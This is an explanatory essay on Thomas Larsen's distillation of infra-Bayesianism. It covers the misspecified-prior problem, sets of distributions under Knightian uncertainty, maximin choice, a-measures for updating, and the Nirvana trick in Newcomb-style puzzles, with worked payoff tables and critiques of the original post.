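# Thomas Larsen's "Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory"

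## What is the post, and what problem does it say Bayesian agents have?

"Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory" is an introductory essay that Thomas Larsen published on the forum LessWrong on 26 May 2022. It explains infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) built for agents in a world too complicated for them to describe in full. Larsen explains how such an agent can hold beliefs about that world, and how it can choose well when somebody has already predicted its choice. An example is Newcomb's problem, a game in which a predictor decides what to put in one of two boxes before the agent chooses.

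Kosoy and Appel had set out the theory in a series of posts that began on 26 August 2020, according to LessWrong's index page *Infra-Bayesianism*. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, they warned that each new concept builds on many earlier ones and that nobody could read the whole series in one sitting. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, called the series "really dense" and attributed this to the theory's complexity, since he thought the two were good at giving intuitions. Larsen used Shimi's guide as a source and wrote a gentler introduction, with many small examples, for people who did not want to start with the mathematics. He wrote it because most people who try the original series seem to "bounce off" it, though this is his impression and he gives no count.

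Larsen was still learning the subject himself. In the summer of 2022 he joined MATS, a training programme in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). In a testimonial on his MATS profile page, *Thomas Larsen*, he says that without the programme he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism on his own, because he liked maths and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He is now a research lead at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation.

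### A world the agent has ruled out

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that repeatedly act and receive observations and rewards. The environment is whatever determines those observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of observations. The agent does not know at the start which environment it faces, so a Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses, called its hypothesis class. In Larsen's account, each hypothesis is a probability distribution over complete descriptions of the world.

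The agent starts by assigning a probability to every hypothesis, which forms its prior. After an observation, it updates by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the total is 1. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities.

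Larsen's example of how this goes wrong is a world made of two bits. The four possible worlds are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a hypothesis assigns each a probability, with the four adding up to 1. For instance, "the first bit is 1 and the second is a fair coin toss" assigns one half to (1,0) and one half to (1,1). In the example, an agent assigns one third to each of the first three worlds and zero to (1,1), which is the true world. When the agent correctly observes that the first bit is 1, it rules out (0,0) and (0,1). Rescaling then gives (1,0) a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 0) = 1, so the agent becomes certain that the second bit is 0 when it is actually 1.

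Even if the agent had initially given (1,0) a probability of one in a million, it would now give it probability 1, because every other world has probability zero. If the agent is offered a bet that pays $1 if the second bit is 0 and costs $1,000 if it is 1, it computes an expected gain of $1, accepts, and loses $1,000. If it then looks at the second bit, it can't update by Bayes' rule, because it would have to divide by the probability it gave to what it just saw, which is zero.

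Larsen calls this the misspecified prior problem. It doesn't arise under realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a related term, "grain of truth", for a prior that gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the predictions of an agent with such a prior eventually come to match what happens, as long as the agent keeps to the same policy. It may stay wrong forever about what it would have seen under another policy.

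The obvious fix in the two-bit world, as Larsen grants, is to put some probability on all four worlds. So the example shows what can go wrong when a hypothesis is missing, but not that any hypothesis has to be missing.

### Why near enough may not be good enough

A Bayesian might shrug at this point. All models are wrong, and an agent that lacks the true hypothesis can settle on the closest one it has. Sometimes that works. Gelb describes an agent that watches an endless series of coin flips and assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Such an agent predicts by Laplace's rule of succession:

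probability of heads next = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the prior is misspecified, because no fixed bias produces strict alternation. The forecast still converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern, but no fixed bias would do better.

Gelb then changes the sequence so that the coin lands in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After 15 flips the agent has seen 5 heads, so it puts the chance of heads at (5 + 1) / (15 + 2) = 6/17, or about 35%. The next 16 flips are all heads. Applying the rule to later flips gives the following.

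| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | What comes next | Flips until the forecast is back at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 = 0.35 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 0.67 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 = 0.34 | 64 heads | 21 |

At the end of every run, the agent gives odds of about two to one in favour of the side that is about to stop coming up. It corrects itself a little more slowly each time, and more data never helps.

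Kosoy made the point more generally in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). Bayesian reasoning with a misspecified prior has no guarantees without a strong assumption, such as that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles down to a stationary distribution. Gelb's coin doesn't settle down, because the share of heads swings forever between about one third and two thirds. Kosoy objects that the real world settles down only at thermodynamic equilibrium, and that everything interesting happens before then.

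Still, the doubling coin is a simple sequence, and a Bayesian agent could predict it if the agent's designer had included "the runs double" among its hypotheses. Larsen needs the stronger claim that no designer could include the true hypothesis for a real environment. He announces two reasons for this and adds a third under a separate heading.

### Can an agent contain itself?

Larsen's first reason concerns embedded agents, which are part of the environment they reason about. To model the whole environment, such an agent would have to model itself in every detail, so its self-model would have to be at least as big as the agent. Larsen writes that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, and that the attempt leads to infinite regress.

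The argument appeared earlier in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to theorising about agents of this kind. In its example, a character called Emmy is contained in her world and must therefore be smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

A commenter under Larsen's post replied that, in this informal form, the argument is "more naturally false than true". The counterexample is a quine, a program that prints its own complete source code. A quine avoids an endless series of copies within copies by holding a template of itself with a gap in it, and a rule that fills the gap with a copy of the template. The commenter proposes constructing a whole world in a similar way, by leaving a hole where the agent's description of the world has to go, compressing everything else, and putting the compressed data in the hole.

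The recipe works only if the rest of the world compresses well enough to fit inside the agent, and the same commenter gave an argument that does hold for why this isn't always possible. Long files outnumber short ones, so no scheme can give every long file a short file of its own. Suppose an environment has 10 bits and the agent occupies 4 of them. The other 6 bits can take 64 patterns, but the agent has only 16 states. Even if the agent can choose its own state, at least 48 patterns have no state to represent them. The same problem arises for any agent that takes up less than half of its environment.

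This is much weaker than what Larsen wrote, and he should have said "not guaranteed" instead of "impossible". It shows that a small agent cannot represent *every* environment it might be in, but its actual environment could still be one it can represent if that environment is regular enough. The commenter allowed that even our own world might qualify, if it turned out to be a simulation with a finite definition and the agent were large enough to know that definition.

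Quines solve a storage problem, but an agent that plans also has to predict. Kosoy's version of the self-reference argument is that nobody can tell you what you are going to do, because you might listen and then do the opposite. Having its own source code doesn't help a program predict itself. If it runs that code to find out what it will do, the run reaches the step where it starts running the code, and so never finishes. The argument about doing the opposite applies only to agents that might defy a forecast, but a general theory has to cover those agents. Kosoy also uses the argument to connect realizability and decision theory, the two topics in Larsen's title. If the environment contains somebody who predicts the agent, the agent cannot predict that predictor, so Newcomb's problem is non-realizable.

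### Minecraft, and the price of a hypothesis

Larsen's argument from size does not depend on self-reference. His example is a person playing Minecraft, a computer game set in an enormous world of blocks. The player is outside the game and interacts with it only through a screen and controls. Alexei, a similar player in *Embedded Agency*, can hold the entire video game in his mind, but Larsen's player has ordinary human limits. This player can consider hypotheses such as "every block is stone", "each block is stone or wood with equal chances, independently of the others", or a richer one that includes some of the game's physics. Larsen says the true distribution over states of the game takes more data than a human head could plausibly hold.

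The Minecraft example is weaker than it looks as an argument about storage, because Minecraft has many regularities. The game's program exactly describes how its worlds come about, and it fits on a laptop. A distribution with no regularities would take far more space. A hundred blocks that can each be stone or wood have about 10^30 arrangements, and such a distribution would need a separate probability for nearly every one.

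Shimi remarks that the setting still counts as non-realizable if the agent knows the true hypothesis but cannot compute it, or can do so only with prohibitive resources. For example, a player who had Minecraft's source code still could not run the game in their head.

That is really the argument from computation, the last and most important one Larsen gives. An agent is a program that runs its hypotheses as parts of itself, and a program cannot call a part that takes longer to run than the program does. In Larsen's example, a program whose running time grows with the logarithm of its input cannot use one whose running time grows in proportion to that input. Every hypothesis therefore takes less computation than the agent, and if the true environment does not, it is missing from the hypothesis class. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that a real-world agent's environment contains the agent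 itself and may contain other agents that are more complex still.

Adding more hypotheses does not help, because the agent must also grow to run them. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method whose hypotheses cover every computable pattern. Running it would require a halting oracle, which no computer can simulate, and none of its hypotheses includes one. Kosoy described the result to Filan as a "dogmatic belief". All of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses have low computational complexity, so the agent assigns probability 1 to the world having low complexity too, which is false.

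A commenter under Gelb's essay argued that an agent can learn that a hypothesis is true without being able to compute it. In the commenter's example, an unknown rule assigns a number to every graph, that is, to every set of points with lines between some of them. The number is either the size of the largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no two points are joined. Both are NP-complete to calculate, so an efficient learner cannot simulate either rule on graphs in general. But a learner that may choose its own graphs can tell the rules apart with one question. It draws five points, joins every pair, and asks for the number, which is 5 under the clique rule and 1 under the other. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the class of hypotheses as a whole,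 not on the complexity of the individual hypotheses in it.

The person who replied under the essay conceded the point but called it mostly immaterial. Outside contrived cases, a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn rarely contains any that are infeasible to evaluate. A class for the real world would have to be one that people can write down in practice and an agent can feasibly learn, and it would have to contain an exact description of the universe. People build learning algorithms because they do not already know what the universe is like, so the class also has to be very broad and mostly uninformative. The respondent thought it extremely implausible that such a class could meet all of these demands.

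That seems right, though it makes the argument from computation a judgement of plausibility, whereas Larsen wrote "necessarily". The learner in the graph example can also do less than it seems. It succeeds because it is allowed to choose a graph on which both rules are trivial. If it were given a large, tangled graph and asked for the number, it could not answer, even though it knows for certain which rule is true. By Shimi's standard it is still in a non-realizable setting, and this inability will be a problem for an agent that has to act on its forecasts.

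Diffractor and Vanessa respond by seeking good behaviour whenever the environment has some easily computed property, such as every other bit being 0, whatever the rest of it is like. This is a weaker goal than learning the whole truth. A single probability distribution can't express such a property without also assigning probabilities to the other bits, so their hypotheses are sets of distributions.

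## How does the post replace one probability distribution with a set, and what does it leave out?

Such an agent faces what Larsen calls Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. A gambler who trusts a coin to be fair has ordinary uncertainty about the next toss. But someone drawing a ball from an urn, knowing only that every ball is red or black, has no basis for choosing one probability of red over another. A Bayesian would probably still say one half, which Larsen thinks is "not agnostic enough".

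His main example is a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits, with the hypothesis "every odd-indexed bit is 0". He represents it by the set of all probability distributions under which this is certain:

H = {p : p(every odd-indexed bit is 0) = 1}

In some members of H the even bits are fair coin tosses. In others they are all 1, spell out the digits of pi, or follow a pattern no computer could produce. One line is enough to describe H, even though some of its members are too complicated for any agent to describe. A small agent can therefore hold a true hypothesis about a world it could never model in full.

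Larsen's formula for H is slightly different, and it admits distributions that it should exclude. It requires every individual sequence with positive probability to have a 0 in every odd place. But if every bit is an independent fair coin toss, each infinite sequence has probability zero, so the condition holds trivially and H includes this distribution, even though about half of the bits in odd places are 1. Kosoy avoided this problem in the interview with Filan by requiring the property itself to have probability one.

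An error in the two-bit example is more likely to confuse newcomers. Larsen supposes that the agent knows the first bit is 1 and is unsure about the second, but then he describes the set of distributions in which the second bit is 1. The correct set contains, for every q from 0 to 1, the distribution that gives (1,1) probability q and (1,0) probability 1 − q.

An agent that spread its probability evenly over the even bits would be committed to strong predictions about them. It would be more than 99.8% sure that between 450 and 550 of the first 1,000 even bits are 1, and would bet on that at odds of hundreds to one. If the even bits were all 1, it would lose the bet. Filan asked Kosoy more generally why a Bayesian could not put a prior over the whole convex set. Kosoy replied that such a prior averages out to a single distribution, so the problem remains.

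### Choosing for the worst case

When a hypothesis is a set, a policy no longer has a single expected utility. Larsen's rule goes by the lowest one:

π* = argmax (π in Π) min (e in E) EU(π, e)

Π is the set of policies the agent can choose from, E is the set of environments that its hypothesis admits, and EU(π, e) is the expected utility of following policy π in environment e. Using the maximin rule, the agent finds each policy's lowest expected utility across E and chooses the policy for which it is highest. Like Kosoy and Appel, Larsen imagines an adversary called Murphy, who looks at the agent's policy and picks the environment in E that is worst for it.

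Larsen puts this rule under the heading "The Minimax Decision Rule", but the formula maximises a minimum. Minimax usually means minimising the largest loss, which is equivalent if a loss is a negative utility. Larsen's summary in words is more misleading. Murphy moves second, so which world is worst depends on the agent's policy, but Larsen describes the agent as maximising expected utility "in the world with the least expected utility", as if it could first find one worst world and then plan for it.

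Let v be the worst-case expected utility of the chosen policy over the environments in E. If the true environment is in E, the agent's expected utility is at least v, and no other policy in Π has a higher guarantee. A particular run can still turn out worse than v, because the guarantee covers only the average. If the true environment is outside E, there is no guarantee. The rule therefore still needs part of the realizability assumption. The true environment must be in E, although the agent does not have to know which member of E it is.

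Suppose an agent with the odd-bit hypothesis can take a bet that pays $1 if the third bit is 0 and costs $1,000 if it is 1. It accepts, since even Murphy cannot make the third bit 1. A second bet pays $1,000 if the fourth bit is 1 and costs $1 if it is 0. The agent declines because the worst case is a loss of $1. An agent with a uniform distribution would value the second bet at $499.50, so declining it gives up a large expected gain if the fourth bit is anything like a coin toss.

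Larsen also requires the set to be convex, so if it contains two distributions p and q, it contains every mixture αp + (1 − α)q, with α between 0 and 1. For a single bit, a distribution is one number, the probability of a 1, and a convex set is an interval such as 0.3 to 0.45. The set of just the two endpoints is not convex, because mixing them with α = 1/3 gives 0.4, which is not in the set. Larsen doesn't mention that a credal set must also be closed. A closed set includes its boundary, so a worst member always exists.

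Adding the mixtures never changes a maximin decision, because a policy's expected utility under a mixture of p and q lies between its expected utilities under p and under q, so the minimum doesn't change. Larsen requires the set to be convex because of what he calls LF-duality (short for Legendre-Fenchel), which he leaves for a later post. With this duality, one can replace the set with a function that gives the worst-case expected value of any payoff. Kosoy told Filan that this is the more elegant way to think about the theory.

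In 1989, decades before infra-Bayesianism, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Besides standard conditions such as transitivity, they assumed that mixing the same sure outcome into two options never changes which one a person prefers, and that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if by maximin over a closed convex set of distributions. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism builds on imprecise probability, the existing theory of such sets, and that its main novelty was connecting that theory with reinforcement learning.

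The set E contains only the environments that fit the hypothesis. Under the odd-bit hypothesis, for example, Murphy controls only the even bits. One commenter under Larsen's post worried that E might contain every possible environment. If it did, the agent would behave as though it lived in the worst possible world and do what the commenter called "some crazy things". Larsen's reply dealt only with Newcomb's problem, where E has one environment for each policy.

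### A bet that no single prior would refuse

Another commenter asked for an advantage unrelated to decision puzzles, and wondered whether infra-Bayesian agents ever have better beliefs or only earn more reward. At least one result is about beliefs alone. It comes from *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, earlier work that Diffractor and Vanessa cite. A forecaster starts with a list of properties that a sequence might have. If the sequence has one of them, the forecasts come to reflect it, even if everything else about the sequence is unpredictable.

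Gelb gives a betting example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. It has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega knows the answers and can predict how its opponent will bet. It chooses one question to ask, and the opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

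Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of answering either question correctly, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and bets. Suppose he would answer yes to both. Omega asks him one he will get wrong, if there is one.

| True answers to A and B | Question Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes, no | B | −$1 |
| no, yes | A | −$1 |
| no, no | either | −$1 |

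The average is (1.10 − 3) / 4 = −$0.475 per round. By symmetry, Bob's other ways of betting on both questions do equally badly.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the answers but has Knightian uncertainty about how Omega chooses the question, so her credal set includes every way the choice might depend on the answers. The worst case for betting on both questions is −$0.475. If she bets on A and refuses B, Omega can ask A exactly when she is wrong about it, for an expected loss of $0.50. Refusing both is worth $0 in every case, so she refuses both.

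A more suspicious prior would not have stopped Bob from betting if it was still a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, with the choice independent of his bet. Under any such prior, whichever question Omega asks, at least one of the two replies has a probability of one half or more, and betting on it has an expected gain of at least $0.05. Gelb says that Bob must either accept an odd causal structure for the world or lose money. The example also shows why it matters that Murphy moves second. If Murphy had to commit to an environment before Ingrid chose her policy, Ingrid could always find a bet with an expected gain of at least $0.05.

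Ingrid could do better than refusing if she had a coin that Omega could not predict. She could toss it to choose between yes and no, and she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, for a guaranteed average of $0.05. Refusing is therefore best only if Omega can predict her coin too. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, partly because an agent shouldn't assume it has random bits that its environment cannot read.

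This is not quite the example the commenter wanted, because Omega still predicts its opponent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent and, separately from their work on Newcomb's problem, tested it in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. Its worst-case regret (the gap between an agent's reward and what the best policy would have earned) was lower than that of classical agents. A maximin agent is designed to protect its worst case, so this result shows that the method can work in practice, but not that it does better on average.

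### The missing prior

So far the agent has had only one hypothesis, and the body of Larsen's post goes no further. In the full theory the agent has many hypotheses, each of them a set, and gives every set an ordinary probability. Larsen says so in a comment, where a reader who stops at the end of the post will miss it. Kosoy gave Filan the resulting rule for scoring a policy. The agent takes the worst case within each set, then averages these worst cases using the prior:

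score of π = p₁ × (worst case of π in E₁) + p₂ × (worst case of π in E₂) + …

This is the better answer to the worry about crazy behaviour. In a discussion under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, a reader imagined an agent playing a gambling game while a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any time, and asked whether a maximin agent would quit the game to say tearful goodbyes. The reply distinguished a 5% probability that anything might happen from complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. Suppose playing is worth 0.8 in a normal game and 0 if the meteor hits, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 either way.

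| Policy | Normal game | Worst case with meteor | Score with a 95%/5% prior | Worst case if both are in one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.8 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent plays if it uses the prior over the two possibilities, but says goodbye if it puts both into one set. Aryal and colleagues call the use of a prior a classical mixture and the use of a set a Knightian mixture, and their agent can nest one inside the other. Larsen's post includes only the Knightian mixture.

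The prior also makes learning possible. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to "every odd bit is 0" and "every odd bit is 1". It can observe the first bit without betting, then bet that every later odd bit has the same value. This policy wins under either hypothesis, whatever Murphy does with the even bits.

With some sets, an agent still can't learn anything from its observations. If Murphy chooses a coin's bias once, before the first toss, an agent that bets by Laplace's rule does well in the long run whatever the bias is. If Murphy can choose a new bias before every toss, no strategy helps, because past tosses carry no information about the next one.

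### Why the agent cannot just update the set

Kosoy told Filan that plain sets of distributions are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start and then follows it. An agent that wants to update its beliefs and reconsider as it goes needs more than that. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, which is called "full Bayesian updating". *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives this method from axioms and credits earlier proposals to Fagin and Halpern, among others. A reader of *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, another introduction, was tempted to summarize the theory in much the same way but suspected that the summary was wrong. In that summary, the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, drops those that turn out to be impossible, and chooses by the minimum over the rest.

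Diffractor and Vanessa use an example to show what is wrong with it. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

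| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" no matter what. If the coin then lands heads, Bayes' rule leaves both environments in the set, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is now indifferent, although it strongly preferred "tails" when it made its plan.

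The agent has left out the utility it could have gained if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" in that case would have contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected utility in COPY, but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. A low reward on heads therefore leaves it with a lower total expected utility in REVERSE HEADS than in COPY. Adding the tails contributions back gives the following values.

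| After seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent now says "tails", as it had planned. This agreement between the original plan and the choice after an observation is called dynamic consistency. According to Kosoy, the general problem is that a maximin plan hedges between branches, and an agent that discards the other branches no longer has a reason to hedge.

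To remember them, the agent needs two extra numbers for each distribution. The result is an a-measure, which Aryal and colleagues write as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is a constant. The value of a payoff f is

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

When the agent makes an observation, it keeps only the part of λμ that fits the observation and adds to b the expected return from the part it removes. In the example, COPY goes from λ = 1 and b = 0 to λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5. REVERSE HEADS ends with λ = 0.5 and b = 0.25.

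The agent then rescales all the values so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has a worst-case value of 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has a worst-case value of 1. Here it subtracts 0.25 and doubles the result. Both scales return to 1, and the constants become 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS, so the only remaining effect of the tails branch is the extra 0.5 for COPY.

The scale matters more when the observation is much more likely in one environment than in another. Suppose its probability is 50% in the first and 1% in the second, and the agent's policy earns 1 in every branch of both. With the scales alone, the two environments would be worth 0.5 and 0.01, so Murphy would pick the second, even though the observation nearly rules it out. Adding the constants, 0.5 and 0.99, brings both totals back to 1.

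If the agent has only one distribution, the constant raises the value of every option equally, so it cannot affect the choice and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the agent must know its utility function and what it would have done in the other branches before it can update. Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in a different mathematical form in 1993, as one of the theory's developers later acknowledged.

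In the full theory, an infradistribution is a set of a-measures, each of which consists of a probability distribution multiplied by a scale, together with a constant. Larsen uses "infra-distribution" for a convex set of ordinary distributions, which is only the simplest case. His comment mentions the scale and the constant, but the post has no example in which the agent needs them.

A commenter under the original introduction questioned whether the agent should stick to its plan. The commenter changed one payoff, so that saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS earns 0.1 instead of 0. The best plan is still to say "tails" every time, because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for matching the coin. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case is 0.1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails". The commenter asked why the earlier self should overrule the later one.

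The reply was that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, which also ties an agent to the beliefs it started with. Guarantees about a learning algorithm are stated from its starting point, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that starting point. This is a good reason for a designer, but it is less persuasive to an agent that is looking at the coin. According to the reply, agents with reason to trust their later reasoning more than their earlier reasoning would need a different kind of rule.

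## How does the post reach one-boxing, and why does the transparent version defeat it?

Larsen applies the maximin rule to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Larsen's version, box A is transparent and holds $1, and box B is opaque. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega, a perfect predictor, has put $100 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. Whatever is in box B, taking both boxes gives the agent $1 more. But agents who one-box leave with $100, and agents who two-box leave with $1.

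Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, given that the agent takes it. It recommends one-boxing because one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full.

The maximin rule alone would give the causal answer. If Omega's prediction is just another unknown, one-boxing earns $100 or $0 and two-boxing earns $101 or $1. Murphy leaves box B empty either way, so the agent two-boxes for a guaranteed $1.

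Larsen avoids this with the Nirvana trick. Each environment hard-codes the policy that Omega predicted. If the agent ever deviates from that policy, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite utility, so Murphy never picks an environment where that would happen. Larsen justifies the trick by arguing that Omega has run the agent's own source code, which makes a mismatch logically impossible.

| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing (box B full) | Omega predicted two-boxing (box B empty) | Worst case |
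|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 100 | ∞ | 100 |
| Two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes. Neither environment reacts to the agent's policy, but Murphy does, and Diffractor and Vanessa use this as an "acausal channel" from the policy to the contents of the box. With infinite reward, the trick works only for deterministic policies. An agent that chose by tossing a coin might contradict either prediction, so its expected utility would be infinite in both environments.

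### Paying after the coin has landed

A commenter thought this looked like evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega is wrong. Larsen agreed that the two match exactly in Newcomb's problem, but said they differ in counterfactual mugging. In that problem, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent a prize only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The prize is $10,000 in Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a later treatment of these puzzles in the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

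An evidential agent that has seen tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before any observation and then sticks to it. Before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, so the updateless agent pays even after seeing tails.

Larsen's reply describes what an updateless agent would do, but doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent would do the same. An infra-Bayesian agent would if it used a-measures. After tails, both environments have a scale of 0.5. The one in which Omega expected payment also has a constant of 5,000, for the prize on the other branch, while the one in which Omega expected a refusal has a constant of 0. Murphy has to choose the environment where Omega's prediction matches the agent's policy, so paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) +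 5,000 = 4,950 and refusing is worth 0. Without the constants, the agent would compare −50 with 0 and refuse, so Larsen's example depends on the part of the theory that his post leaves out.

Gelb adds a puzzle called XOR blackmail, in which evidential reasoning loses money. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner's choice writes a letter saying that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is true. Once it arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But an owner who pays gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner who refuses loses $10,000 on average.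 Infra-Bayesian and causal agents both refuse.

### When the agent can see into both boxes

In transparent Newcomb's problem, box B is transparent too. Omega has put $100 in it if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B *on finding it full*. A policy now specifies what the agent does if box B is empty and what it does if box B is full. The policy (2,1) means taking two boxes if box B is empty and one box if it is full, and the other three policies are written the same way. There are four environments, one for each policy that Omega might have predicted.

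| Policy | Predicted (1,1), box full | Predicted (1,2), box empty | Predicted (2,1), box full | Predicted (2,2), box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 100 | 0 | 100 | ∞ | 0 |
| (1,2) | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| (2,1) | 100 | ∞ | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,2) | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Omega is always right, so policies (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) would really earn 100, 0, 100 and 1. The maximin rule rejects (1,1), one of the two best policies, and ties the other, (2,1), with (2,2). Larsen says that (2,2) is worse than the 100 guaranteed by (1,1) or (1,2), but he seems to mean (2,1) rather than (1,2), which earns nothing.

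The problem is in the last column. Suppose the agent's policy is (2,1) and Murphy picks the environment in which Omega predicted (2,2). Omega expects the agent to take both boxes if box B is full, so it leaves box B empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. Omega was wrong about what the agent would do if box B were full, but the agent never sees a full box and so cannot prove the error. The agent is therefore not sent to Nirvana, and Murphy can use the false prediction without penalty.

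Larsen argues that the approach fails on the transparent version because the game violates pseudocausality, which requires that an environment not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Against an agent with policy (2,2), Omega leaves box B empty because of what the agent would do if it saw the box full, which never happens.

His wording is stricter than it needs to be. Gelb describes a mirror-image game in which Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on finding it *empty*. The best policy is (1,2), which always finds box B full and takes both boxes, for $101 with Larsen's payoffs. Omega's decision again depends on a situation this agent never meets. Yet the maximin rule selects the right policy, because if Murphy picks an environment with an empty box, the agent takes only that box, contradicts the prediction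 and goes to Nirvana.

This game satisfies Gelb's formal condition, which requires an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π* is also optimal. The original transparent game does not satisfy it. Policy (2,2) always leads to an empty box and $1, which is consistent with (2,1), but (2,2) is not optimal, so (2,1) cannot serve as π*. Policy (1,2) rules out (1,1) in the same way.

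### A small chance of error

Larsen fixes this by letting Omega make the wrong prediction with probability ε. Whatever its policy, the agent then has some chance of seeing a full box and some chance of seeing an empty one, so if its policy differs from the predicted one, it has some chance of reaching Nirvana. Because Nirvana has infinite utility, any chance of reaching it makes the expected utility infinite, so Murphy has to pick the environment that matches the agent's policy.

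| Policy | Expected utility in the matching environment | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 100(1 − ε) | 99 |
| (1,2) | 101ε | 1.01 |
| (2,1) | 100(1 − ε) + ε | 99.01 |
| (2,2) | (1 − ε) + 101ε | 2 |

The agent now chooses (2,1), as an updateless agent would. Larsen assumes that ε is at most 0.01, but (2,1) stays the best policy until ε reaches 99/199, or about 0.497, when Omega's predictions are barely better than a coin toss.

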